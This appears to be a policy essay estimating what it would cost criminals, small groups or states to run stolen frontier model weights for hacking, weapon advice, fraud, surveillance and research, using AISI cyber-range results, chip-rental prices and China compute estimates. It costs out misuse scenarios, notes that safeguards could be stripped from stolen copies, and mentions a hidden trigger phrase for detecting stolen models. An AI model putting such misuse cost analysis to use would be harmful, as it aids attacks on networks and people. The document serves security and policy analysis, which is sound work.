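The bill could be lower mainly because agents mostly reread text. At each turn, an agent reads everything so far, writes a short command and gets the result. SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads* explains that the model has already processed nearly all of the text it reads at each turn. If the KV cache still holds the results of that processing, the chips don't have to repeat it. A user who counts every token read will therefore reach 100 million quickly, but most of those tokens are very cheap.

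SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* uses recordings of real coding agents on the B300, a newer chip, and reports 71,955 tokens a second per chip when each user gets 50 a second. At Sarı's median rent of $9.32 an hour for a B300, 100 million tokens of this kind cost $3.60 on a full server. A thousand such tasks cost $3,600 and take two days. Costs can therefore fall below the bottom of the range in the table.

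For a single agent, though, the saving mostly disappears. In the coding sessions behind Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, the average input is about 27,000 tokens and the median output about 150. If the agent writes one token in every 200, it writes 500,000 tokens during a 100-million-token task, which takes 2.8 hours at 50 tokens a second. Renting a B200 server for that long costs the thief $178, however little compute the rereading takes.

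Counting written tokens also gives a way to check how many chips 100,000 agents would need. The chat measurement implies between three and four streams per B200. The agent measurement implies about seven per B300 if one token in 200 is written, so the fleet might need only 14,000 chips. DeepSeek's 2025 service would have handled the same number of streams on about 2,000 H800s, but at less than half the speed and with short texts, averaging about 5,000 tokens. Running 100,000 agents on a model like V4-Pro therefore seems to take between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of chips, and a much larger closed model could need more.

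### Why API prices are a poor substitute

Developers publish what they charge for access through an API, the interface that lets customers' programs send text to the model. These prices are the only public figures for closed models, but they can differ from running costs. SemiAnalysis gives OpenAI's price for GPT-5.5 as $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. With eight tokens read for each one written, the 100-million-token task would cost $778, more than five times as much as with V4-Pro.

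That doesn't show that GPT-5.5 needs five times as much chip time. OpenAI charged twice as much for it as for GPT-5.4, and offered a priority service at 2.5 times the standard price for the same model. Prices also have to cover research, training, staff and spare capacity, and they depend on what customers will accept. DeepSeek has given a rare account of how its prices compare with its chip costs. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*, the chips for DeepSeek's 24-hour sample cost $87,072, while billing every token at R1's prices would have brought in $562,027. On those figures, the API price was about 6.5 times the cost of the chips.

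Competition narrows the gap between price and cost for open-weight models, because anyone can host V4-Pro and a host that charges too much loses its customers. DeepInfra's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* lists $1.30 per million input tokens and $2.60 per million output tokens, and SiliconFlow's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* lists $1.32 and $3.96. The 100-million-token task costs $144 at DeepInfra and $161 at SiliconFlow, not much more than the $139 for renting the chips. But the hosts presumably pay less for chips than a thief would pay to rent them. At $1.73 per chip-hour, the chip time costs $30. A large operator with cheap chips can therefore profit by selling tokens for about what a newcomer would pay to produce them.

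Thieves don't pay for the developer's research, but they also don't get its chip prices, large batches or serving engineers. Running a stolen closed model could therefore cost them more or less than the developer's API price, and one job on an otherwise empty server may well cost more.

### What happens to the bills after a year

The January 2025 forum post on inference scaling predicted that costs would fall about tenfold a year. If that applied to all three workloads, a year from now the single task would cost $14, the thousand tasks $14,000 and the 100,000 agents $540,000 a day.

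DeepSeek's 2026 results partly support a fall of that size. Straight after pretraining, V4-Flash scored higher than V3.2, the company's 2025 model, on most of DeepSeek's tests. With a million tokens of context, V4-Flash needs 10% as much computation per token as V3.2. So for very long texts, DeepSeek cut the computation needed for a given level of performance about tenfold from one model to the next. The saving is smaller for short texts, because much of it comes from using less computation to refer back to earlier tokens.

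Less computing doesn't always mean a proportionally smaller bill, because the price of chip time also changes, and it has been rising. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, citing the data company Silicon Data, reports that spot rents for the B200 were 28% higher in November than in May. Sarı's median for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 per hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, partly because the chips in the group changed. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) lists the B200 at $9.52 on 28 November, a price that would raise all three bills by 19%.

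The rent for an H100, the main AI chip of 2023, had stopped falling by July 2025. In SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, it drops from $6.62 per hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, and is $2.80 in March 2026. By March 2026, chips for immediate rental had sold out.

The tenfold figure also does not apply directly to stolen weights, because much of the fall in the price of a fixed level of performance comes from new, smaller models that match older, larger ones. The stolen model stays the same size, so it gets cheaper to run only as chips and serving software improve. To benefit from smaller models, the thief would have to train a replacement or switch to somebody else's.

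Hardware and software improvements are both substantial. In SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, running DeepSeek R1 cost $0.59 per million tokens on Nvidia's H100 and $0.082 on the newer GB200, a sevenfold difference at what a large owner pays. Shan and colleagues found that software alone raised V4-Pro's output on the B200 by a factor of about 1.7 in the six weeks after the model's release, though the easiest improvements come in the first weeks after a release.

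If a new generation of chips takes about two years, a sevenfold gain works out to between two and three times a year. With some software progress as well, it seems reasonable to guess that the cost of running a frozen model falls to a third each year. After one year, the three bills would be about $46, $46,000 and $1.8 million a day if rents stayed the same. If rents instead kept rising by 28% every six months, they would go up by 64% in the year, and the single task would cost about $76.

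## What can criminals and small groups do with the compute they can afford?

According to the January 2025 forum post on inference scaling, terrorist groups would probably struggle to use a model that cost $3,000 a task. Hacking is the best field for testing this, because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run the same attacks at many inference budgets and published the costs. Based on its figures, a criminal group can afford long reasoning for a single attack, and often for hundreds.

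AISI uses two kinds of test. In its narrow tasks, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in one system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In its cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks, the model has to link dozens of steps into one attack. The token budgets count both what the model reads and what it writes, and most of the tokens in a long run probably come from rereading, as with other agents.

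### What a hard attack costs

AISI and Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, gave models much larger budgets than testers normally allow. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its narrow tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. An attempt with the 50-million limit cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. RAND's lowest class of attacker, an amateur with up to $1,000, could therefore pay for at least 16 attempts at AISI's most expensive task.

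The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. At that rate, a group with a tenth of a richer attacker's token budget would succeed about 18 points less often, which is a handicap but doesn't put the task out of reach.

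Attacking a whole network takes more tokens. The Last Ones, AISI's best-known cyber range, is a 32-step attack on about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier, and GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. A group using V4-Pro or GLM-5.2 could easily have paid for more tokens, but it needed a better model.

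Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that the model was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token cap, so the test didn't measure the most it could do.

A single task looks affordable even if it is much longer. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take: thousands for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. At the Opus runs' price of 85 cents per million tokens, five billion tokens cost $4,250. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend, and AISI has tested it only in hacking and software engineering.

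Better models also need fewer tokens to complete a task. AISI's suite includes six narrow tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens, and completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. A model's successor may therefore need far fewer tokens for something the model could do only with a large budget. That makes the cost of inference a weaker protection and gives a group with little compute a stronger reason to want the newest weights.

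Success on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, also depends on the model. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't plant a route through it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run that finished, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's record as 12 out of 12, with the quickest run taking 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of compute. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency, responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). OpenAI's safeguards were off during the tests. A thief could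 remove them from a stolen copy, so the results are a better guide to what a thief could do than a test of the public version would be.

### Where extra tokens stop helping

Extra tokens may improve results more in hacking than in most other tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (June 2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues compared seven benchmarks, including AISI's narrow tasks and The Last Ones. On the other five, they tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They raised the token limits well above usual, let the software summarise earlier work when it grew too long, and let models answer more than once. The table gives the average improvement over the largest token budget that testers commonly use.

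| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | Work on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
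| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Scores on the two software tests appear to rise little with larger token budgets, partly because testers already allow large ones. AISI found a gain of about 25% on the same tests between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. All ten models tested on the narrow hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

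The likely reason is feedback. A model attacking a computer can check whether the attack worked and try something else if it didn't. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points when the model was told whether each one was correct, but only 9 when it wasn't. Medical questions provide no such feedback, and using more tokens on them mostly produced repetition. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold and only 12 problems from FrontierMath, so a better setup might show larger gains on the tests where more tokens appeared to help little.

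They also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones on the same total budget. Using ten attempts raised the success rate on HealthBench from 50% to 78%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%. The ten-attempt scores count a success if any of the ten answers is good enough, so someone still has to pick out the good answer. An expert might manage that, but a novice asking for advice often couldn't.

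Newer models gained less from splitting the budget across several attempts, and on FrontierMath three of them did better with one long attempt. This is a drawback for a thief with a single job, because one chain of reasoning leaves most of a rented server idle.

### What AISI's prices leave out

Failed runs add to the cost of each success, so Irregular suggests dividing the cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. At $85 a run, a success costs $283 if the model succeeds three times in ten and $850 if it succeeds once in ten. At the lower rate, a group that wanted a 90% chance of at least one success would need 22 runs, for $1,870. The open-weight Kimi K3 succeeded at that rate on The Last Ones, completing it once in ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

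A real company might notice an attacker's first attempt and close the hole. The Last Ones has no security staff and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model can fail nine times and start again. On a real network, the number of attempts depends on the victim's defences, and spending more on tokens doesn't help much. Zero Energy partly addresses this objection by having stronger controls, but Thesis9 points out that nobody was watching that network either, and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

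The Last Ones also starts with the attacker already inside the network. A criminal group first has to gain that access itself, buy it, or find a target where access is easy to get.

These are also API prices, which a thief wouldn't get. At the speeds measured for V4-Pro, running one agent through 100 million tokens on a rented server would cost $178, about 150 times AISI's figure of $1.19. AISI warns that real costs may differ because it ran the open-weight models through other hosts. If the thief runs ten attempts at once on the same server, each costs about $18. If the stolen model is ten times slower, those ten attempts cost $1,780 in total.

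The newest models may also cost more per token than Opus 4.6, which never finished The Last Ones. Suppose a model that can finish it costs five times as much to run, or $425 per attempt, and succeeds once in ten attempts. Each success would then cost $4,250, and the $1 million that RAND allows a criminal syndicate for a break-in would pay for 235 successes. Zero Energy suggests that this cost estimate may be too high, since its quickest run cost less than the Opus runs on an easier network, though its slower runs presumably cost more.

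### Skill

Until recently, lack of skill would have stopped many people before the cost of tokens did. In 2025, RAND gave novices and more technical users AI chatbots and eight hours to work on a set of hacking challenges. They almost never solved the harder ones, and the chatbots brought no statistically significant benefit. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). It solved each one in under an hour. The prompts contained no real hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a program hung. Solving all the challenges cost less than $20 in total.

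This shows how quickly better weights and a good scaffold can replace skill that a large inference budget alone might not have. But the targets were passive and deliberately vulnerable, so a novice may still be unable to break into a well-run company.

Unlike Claude Code's customers, a thief needs the skill to get the stolen model running correctly and connect it to a scaffold. An experienced criminal group could probably hire someone who can do this. A small cell that knows nothing about machine learning may find it harder than paying for the server, though it could also wait for somebody else to publish or sell a working version.

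### How the number of tasks changes the bill

The next table compares kinds of misuse, using the size and measured speed of V4-Pro. The amounts of work are invented, except in the first row. For fraud and flaw-hunting, the lower costs assume a full server of B300 chips and an agent that mostly rereads text. The higher costs assume ordinary chat on B200s. The intrusion row assumes B200s throughout and allows for a partly idle server. Costs and times could be ten times higher for a larger closed model.

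| Purpose | Work | Tokens | Cost | Time on one server | Probable first obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on one weapon | One person's questions over two months | 1.4 million | $10,000 | 156 hours of use | Laboratory skill and materials |
| One intrusion | 10 attempts | 1 billion | $180 to $4,000 | 3 to 62 hours | Getting in without being noticed |
| Mass fraud | 100,000 victims, 200,000 tokens each | 20 billion | $700 to $28,000 | 10 hours to 18 days | Reaching victims and collecting money |
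| Searching for flaws | 10,000 targets, one attempt each | 1 trillion | $36,000 to $1.4 million | 3 weeks to 2.5 years | Chip time |
| The same search with retries | 10,000 targets, 10 attempts each | 10 trillion | $360,000 to $14 million | 7 months to 25 years | Chip time |

### Advice on one weapon

Getting a model's advice on making a chemical or biological weapon may take almost no inference, since instructions and some help with failed laboratory work would fit into a few long conversations. The best experimental evidence partly supports this, but it also suggests that the advice may not get a novice very far.

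Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They worked for eight weeks without human guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

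The AI group did somewhat better on the intermediate steps. More of them succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), and they got further through most of the procedures. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. So few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial probably rules out a very large benefit from those models, but not a moderate one.

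These novices had enough inference. The heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks, which would cost about $11 at GPT-5.5's API prices. People who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for the comparison. The models often made mistakes on the task that required analysing DNA, and participants may not have known enough to spot them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

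The developers' safety classifiers were switched off during the trial, so the AI group had something close to what a thief would get. The researchers also gave everyone an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials. A terrorist cell would have to obtain these itself, so it would face larger obstacles than the participants did. But the models are now well over a year out of date, and participants asked questions by hand. Nobody had an agent use 100 million tokens to check a plan, so the trial didn't test Ord's case of a person who uses a lot of compute on a few questions. HealthBench's flat curve is weak evidence that this would help less in biology than in hacking.

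Running a stolen model privately would cost such a person far more than $11. The trial had 39 sessions of four hours, and reserving a server for all 156 hours would cost about $10,000, nearly all of it for time when the chips are idle. A cell with any money could still afford that. The cost of running a reasoning model therefore does little to stop thieves from using it for weapon advice. Any protection comes mostly from the difficulty of doing the laboratory work and getting the materials.

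### Mass fraud

Fraud needs far more text than advice on a weapon, but a much weaker model can write it. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimates the computing needed for past cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning and faked images, including the automated campaign around the Brexit referendum. Puri listed the posts, emails, images and recordings each case would require, measured the computing for each piece on an Nvidia V100, a chip from 2017, and varied the assumptions in simulations. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, were more than enough for even the highest estimates.

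Those ten chips couldn't hold V4-Pro, so they couldn't run it. Puri assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters would be good enough, though he concedes that nobody has fully proved this for the campaigns he studied. He cites some suggestive evidence, including an experiment in which an open model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group. Anyone can download a model of that size, so a fraud gang has little reason to steal frontier weights for this kind of work.

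A frontier model might be worth more in a fraud that depends on long, convincing conversations with each victim. In the table, 100,000 of these conversations cost at most $28,000, or $280,000 if the stolen model is ten times as expensive to run. A gang that takes a few hundred dollars from one in every hundred people it talks to would cover even the higher cost. Reaching that many people and moving the money would probably be harder than paying for inference.

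### Thousands of targets

Compute starts to limit a group when it wants to search thousands of systems for flaws. At 100 million tokens per target, one attempt at each of 10,000 targets costs between $36,000 and $1.4 million. Ten attempts at each could cost up to $14 million, far more than the $1 million budget RAND assigns to criminal syndicates. With a larger model, even one attempt at each target might be too expensive.

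An attacker's limited compute protects strong systems more than weak ones. Each doubling of the tokens adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so going from 2 million tokens to 4 million helps as much as going from 25 million to 50 million, with less than a tenth of the extra tokens. A group that is short of chips therefore gets more successes by trying many weak systems briefly than by working at length on a few strong ones. Weak systems should be plentiful, because NCSC expects a divide by 2027 between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. It also thinks AI tools will very probably give more groups, state and non-state, the means to break in.

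Speed may be a tighter limit than money. One server can run 28 to 56 agents at a useful pace, so it would take at least three weeks to try 10,000 targets once. If defenders fix a newly discovered flaw within a few days, most of those attempts would come too late. Ten servers would cut the time to about two days for the same total cost, but a criminal group would have to find 80 scarce chips at short notice, from hosts that don't ask how they will be used.

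## What does a state gain by running stolen weights on a large fleet?

A state with tens of thousands of chips could run a search in days that would take a criminal group's single server between seven months and 25 years. The search consists of ten attempts at each of 10,000 targets, so the 100,000 agents priced earlier could make one attempt each, all at once. This would take 62 hours on about 28,000 B200s, or about three hours on 14,000 B300s if the agents mostly reread old text.

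### What to do with 100,000 copies

A state can easily spread the hacking of many targets over a large fleet, because an agent attacking one network doesn't have to wait for the others. The state gains more if it gets the model before defenders do. If the model has already been released, defenders may have used it to search the same software. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter chip controls, reports in its policy paper *2028* (2026) that access to Claude Mythos Preview helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

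Stealing a frontier model probably helps a state less with surveillance and intelligence analysis than the volume of reading suggests. Reading 10,000 tokens of messages a day from each of 100 million people would mean processing a trillion tokens, about a quarter of what the 100,000 agents process daily. Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out repression, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. But most messages are dull, and a small, cheap model can sort them. The state needs a frontier model only for harder work, such as piecing together a plot from years of intercepted documents.

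Using the model throughout an economy takes the most copies and seems to be the weakest reason to steal it. China has over 700 million workers, so even a few million agents would add little to its workforce unless each did the work of many people. Offering the model to businesses would also make the theft easier to discover. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggests that a developer could train its model to give a hidden response to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on a service it suspects of running the stolen model.

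A state with good AI laboratories of its own would probably value a stolen model most for AI research, provided the model is good enough to speed that research up. A better training method improves every model the state builds afterwards, including the ones it uses for hacking and surveillance, even though the stolen model itself stays the same. The gains from hacking and spying don't last as long, because victims can close a hacked network and intelligence goes out of date.

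### How many chips China has

Because chips differ so much, analysts convert them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 (H100e), usually by dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria uses this unit to add up the compute Chinese organisations get from all sources, up to roughly the end of 2025.

| Source | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
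|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

About 1.8 million H100e were inside China, excluding rented chips. The research institute Epoch AI used a different method, and its figures imply a similar total of about 1.9 million. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the compute in the leading chips sold worldwide, excluding smuggled ones. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total.

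In one forecast, legally imported H200s, an improved version of the H100, were to supply about 60% of the compute China would acquire in 2026. But the first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August, and James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of the H200s that the US allowed each company had to stay outside the mainland. Beijing also refused most deliveries, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In November Nvidia stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the latest quarter, as Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

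Domestic production has therefore become China's main source of AI chips. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that Chinese designs will take nearly 90% of the country's high-end market this year. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100e. Adding that to the 1.9 million H100e gives about 2.8 million H100e inside China at the end of 2026, not counting other Chinese chipmakers' output or this year's imports and smuggling.

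American companies have far more AI compute than China. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 71% of the world's total. Google alone had around 5 million. Nvidia will probably ship another 23 million in 2026. If the same five companies buy 70% of that, they will end the year with about 30 million, roughly 11 times what China has at home.

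These ratios may overstate the American advantage at inference. The speed at which a chip generates text depends heavily on how fast it can read its memory, which H100e doesn't measure. Before April 2025, Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with export limits on arithmetic speed. Together they count as only 224,000 H100e, but ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 at serving a model. Counting each H20 as a full H100 would raise the 2025 home fleet from 1.8 million to 3.1 million H100e. That is probably the upper limit, because large batches also need fast arithmetic.

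### How many copies the fleet could run

A B200 equals about 2.5 H100e, so the 28,000 B200s needed for 100,000 agents come to 70,000 H100e. The lower estimate of 14,000 B300s comes to about 35,000 H100e. In a second ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino assumes that one H100e processes 0.8 million tokens an hour. At that rate, the agents' 3.9 trillion tokens a day would take about 200,000 H100e, which gives a third estimate. The next table divides each fleet by each of these three estimates.

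| Fleet at the end of 2025 | H100e | Agents at the low estimate of chips needed | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips inside China | 1.8 million | 5.1 million | 2.6 million | 900,000 |
| The same plus rented chips | 2.8 million | 8 million | 4 million | 1.4 million |
| Five largest US owners | 14 million | 40 million | 20 million | 7 million |

These figures assume a model like V4-Pro and a fleet used only to run it. If a stolen frontier model took ten times as much chip time per agent, the fleet could run a tenth as many agents.

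The agents would displace other uses of China's compute. Corvino estimates that all of China's inference takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously. This includes about 50,000 for businesses, 30,000 for recommendations in shopping and video apps, and 45,000 for surveillance, military and industrial work. Training takes another 128,000. At the middle estimate, 100,000 agents would need more compute than all Chinese businesses use for inference, and over half as much as China uses for training.

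They might not have to displace anything, because Corvino thinks only a fifth of China's chips are working, with the rest in transit, in newly built data centres or in reserve. That share is a guess, and his total depends on it. China would have 5.6 million H100e if the share were 10%, but only 1.9 million if it were 30%. Still, some chips are probably idle, and a government that badly wanted 70,000 H100e could order companies to give them up.

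A million agents would need 700,000 H100e. Corvino thinks China must have installed at least 558,000 to do all of its present AI work. To run a million agents, the state would have to find a lot of idle chips or shut down much of what its companies now run.

### Heim's argument about concentration

A country short of chips can do well at one project but badly at many. Lennart Heim, who studies compute and AI policy, explains why in the RAND commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) by comparing chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with one production line can still make an excellent product, but can't make it in large numbers or try out many new products. Similarly, China can put enough chips into a few training runs to match American models, but it can't support as many leading companies, train as many models at once or serve as many users as the United States can.

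Heim thinks of AI systems as virtual employees, whose number depends on a country's compute. He wrote that the United States had roughly ten times China's capacity and could run proportionally more of them, although the chart in the same piece shows the United States with 77% of the world's compute and China with 12%, which is closer to six times. He considers widespread use a larger advantage than having the best model for a few months.

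He was writing about models that China trains itself, but the argument applies at least as well to stolen ones. Theft removes the cost of training, which China can already afford for a few models, but not the shortage of chips to run them. Still, the shortage won't protect anyone from a use that Beijing considers urgent. Heim estimated that matching 100,000 B200s would take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. By that ratio, 100,000 agents would need 84,000 910Cs, about an eighth of the 650,000 that ChinaTalk estimates China has acquired.

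### Export controls aimed at inference

If China lacks the chips for widespread use, the United States can limit the value of stolen weights, even after a theft, by limiting China's access to the chips that run them. Heim complained that chips suited to deployment, like the H20, kept reaching China long after the US government had banned more powerful ones for training.

A rule on rented chips, issued on 16 November 2026, requires suppliers to have an American licence for any data centre, anywhere, that serves companies from China and certain other countries and exceeds 12 million units of "aggregate TPP" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). A chip's TPP is its speed multiplied by the number of bits in its calculations. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is around 760 H100s, enough for roughly 1,100 agents at the middle estimate.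 The rule therefore affects rented fleets but hardly affects the single server that a small actor would use.

China probably wouldn't run stolen weights in somebody else's data centre, where the owner might copy or report them. But its companies can move ordinary work abroad, which frees chips at home. King (2026) calculated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of the American cloud could already be raising China's compute by over 60%. If Chinese companies couldn't rent compute abroad, China would have to divide its domestic chips between the stolen model and ordinary work.

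A common objection to export controls is that they push China to build its own chip industry faster. As Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang long argued that giving up the Chinese market would harm American technology. Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips suggests that it wants a domestic industry whether or not Washington allows sales. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the Chinese debate, describes the worry that imports would leave the country dependent on a supply Washington could cut at any time. Anthropic says China's main semiconductor programmes began years before the controls.

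Huawei also produces far less computing power than Nvidia. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much in 2026, and perhaps around 1% through 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 wouldn't bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output.

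Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by less in inference than in training. Nvidia's B300 does 6.75 times as much 4-bit arithmetic as Huawei's Ascend 950DT but reads memory only twice as fast. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar. However, Huawei can't make many 950DTs because it doesn't have enough of the high-bandwidth memory they need. Epoch AI expects it to make about 320,000 this year, a quarter of them with smuggled memory. Another 750,000 chips will have slower memory, which makes them suitable for processing a user's text but not for generating the answer. Controls on memory and the machines that make it may therefore restrict large-scale inference more than another limit on arithmetic would.

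At the middle estimate, the 660,000 H100e that smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025 could run more than 900,000 agents. Sellers in China's grey market describe orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time, and one described an order of 2,000. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit trade, found public institutions, including universities and research institutes, among the likely recipients of restricted chips.

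Even very successful export controls would leave China able to use a stolen model for a few things. If controls had kept half of the 1.8 million H100e out of the country, the remaining 900,000 would still be nearly 13 times what 100,000 agents need. Export controls can prevent a stolen model from spreading through China's economy, but they do much less to prevent its use in a single hacking campaign or research programme.

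### Why an unreleased research model may be the best target

A developer may use its newest model internally for months before selling it. Banerjee imagines that OpenAI has a GPT-8 that speeds up its AI research fivefold. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research too, and would find it far easier to overtake the leader. He thinks the theft is worth less if the model doesn't speed up research. A released model is also worth less to steal, since foreign researchers can often make some use of it through ordinary accounts.

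Whether a model could have such an effect depends partly on its research taste, the ability to choose good problems, design informative experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well 20 models design and interpret experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model chose which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, carried them out. The researchers recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. By this measure, a model that reaches the expert's score with half the experimental compute has twice the expert's taste.

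Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 on this scale, and efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the trend continues, a model stolen three months before release could be twice as good at directing experiments as anything on the market. A thief would have to start using it almost immediately, because public models would catch up in about three months.

Taste multiplies the compute available for experiments, so the gain depends on how much compute the thief has. As a rough illustration, suppose all 128,000 H100e that Corvino assigns to training in China were available for experiments. Running 10,000 agents would use 7,000, leaving 121,000. If the agents made those go 2.3 times as far, they would be equivalent to 278,000. Running 100,000 agents would use 70,000, and at the same multiplier the remaining 58,000 would be equivalent to only 133,000, hardly more than the original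 pool.

So for research, a moderate number of very good copies may be better than an enormous number, unless the extra copies find ways to make progress with fewer experiments. The illustration also overstates the thief's gain. About 20 organisations share that training pool, and Chinese laboratories already have models that help with their research, so the stolen one wouldn't be replacing unaided human experts.

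There is also some evidence that agents are weaker at other parts of research. In *rTaste* (2026), agents read a recent paper, proposed five inexpensive experiments and predicted the results. Their forecasts beat a simple base rate, but weren't measurably better when the agents could read and search for themselves. The agents picked the most valuable of their own proposals more often than chance, but they were worse at judging proposals than at producing them. The paper also cites a risk assessment of four leading laboratories, in which METR saw no sign that they let agents choose research directions or control spending. TasteVal supplies the problem, so a high score doesn't show that a model can decide what a laboratory should work on. But a state with capable scientists can decide that for itself and use the stolen model for the experiments.

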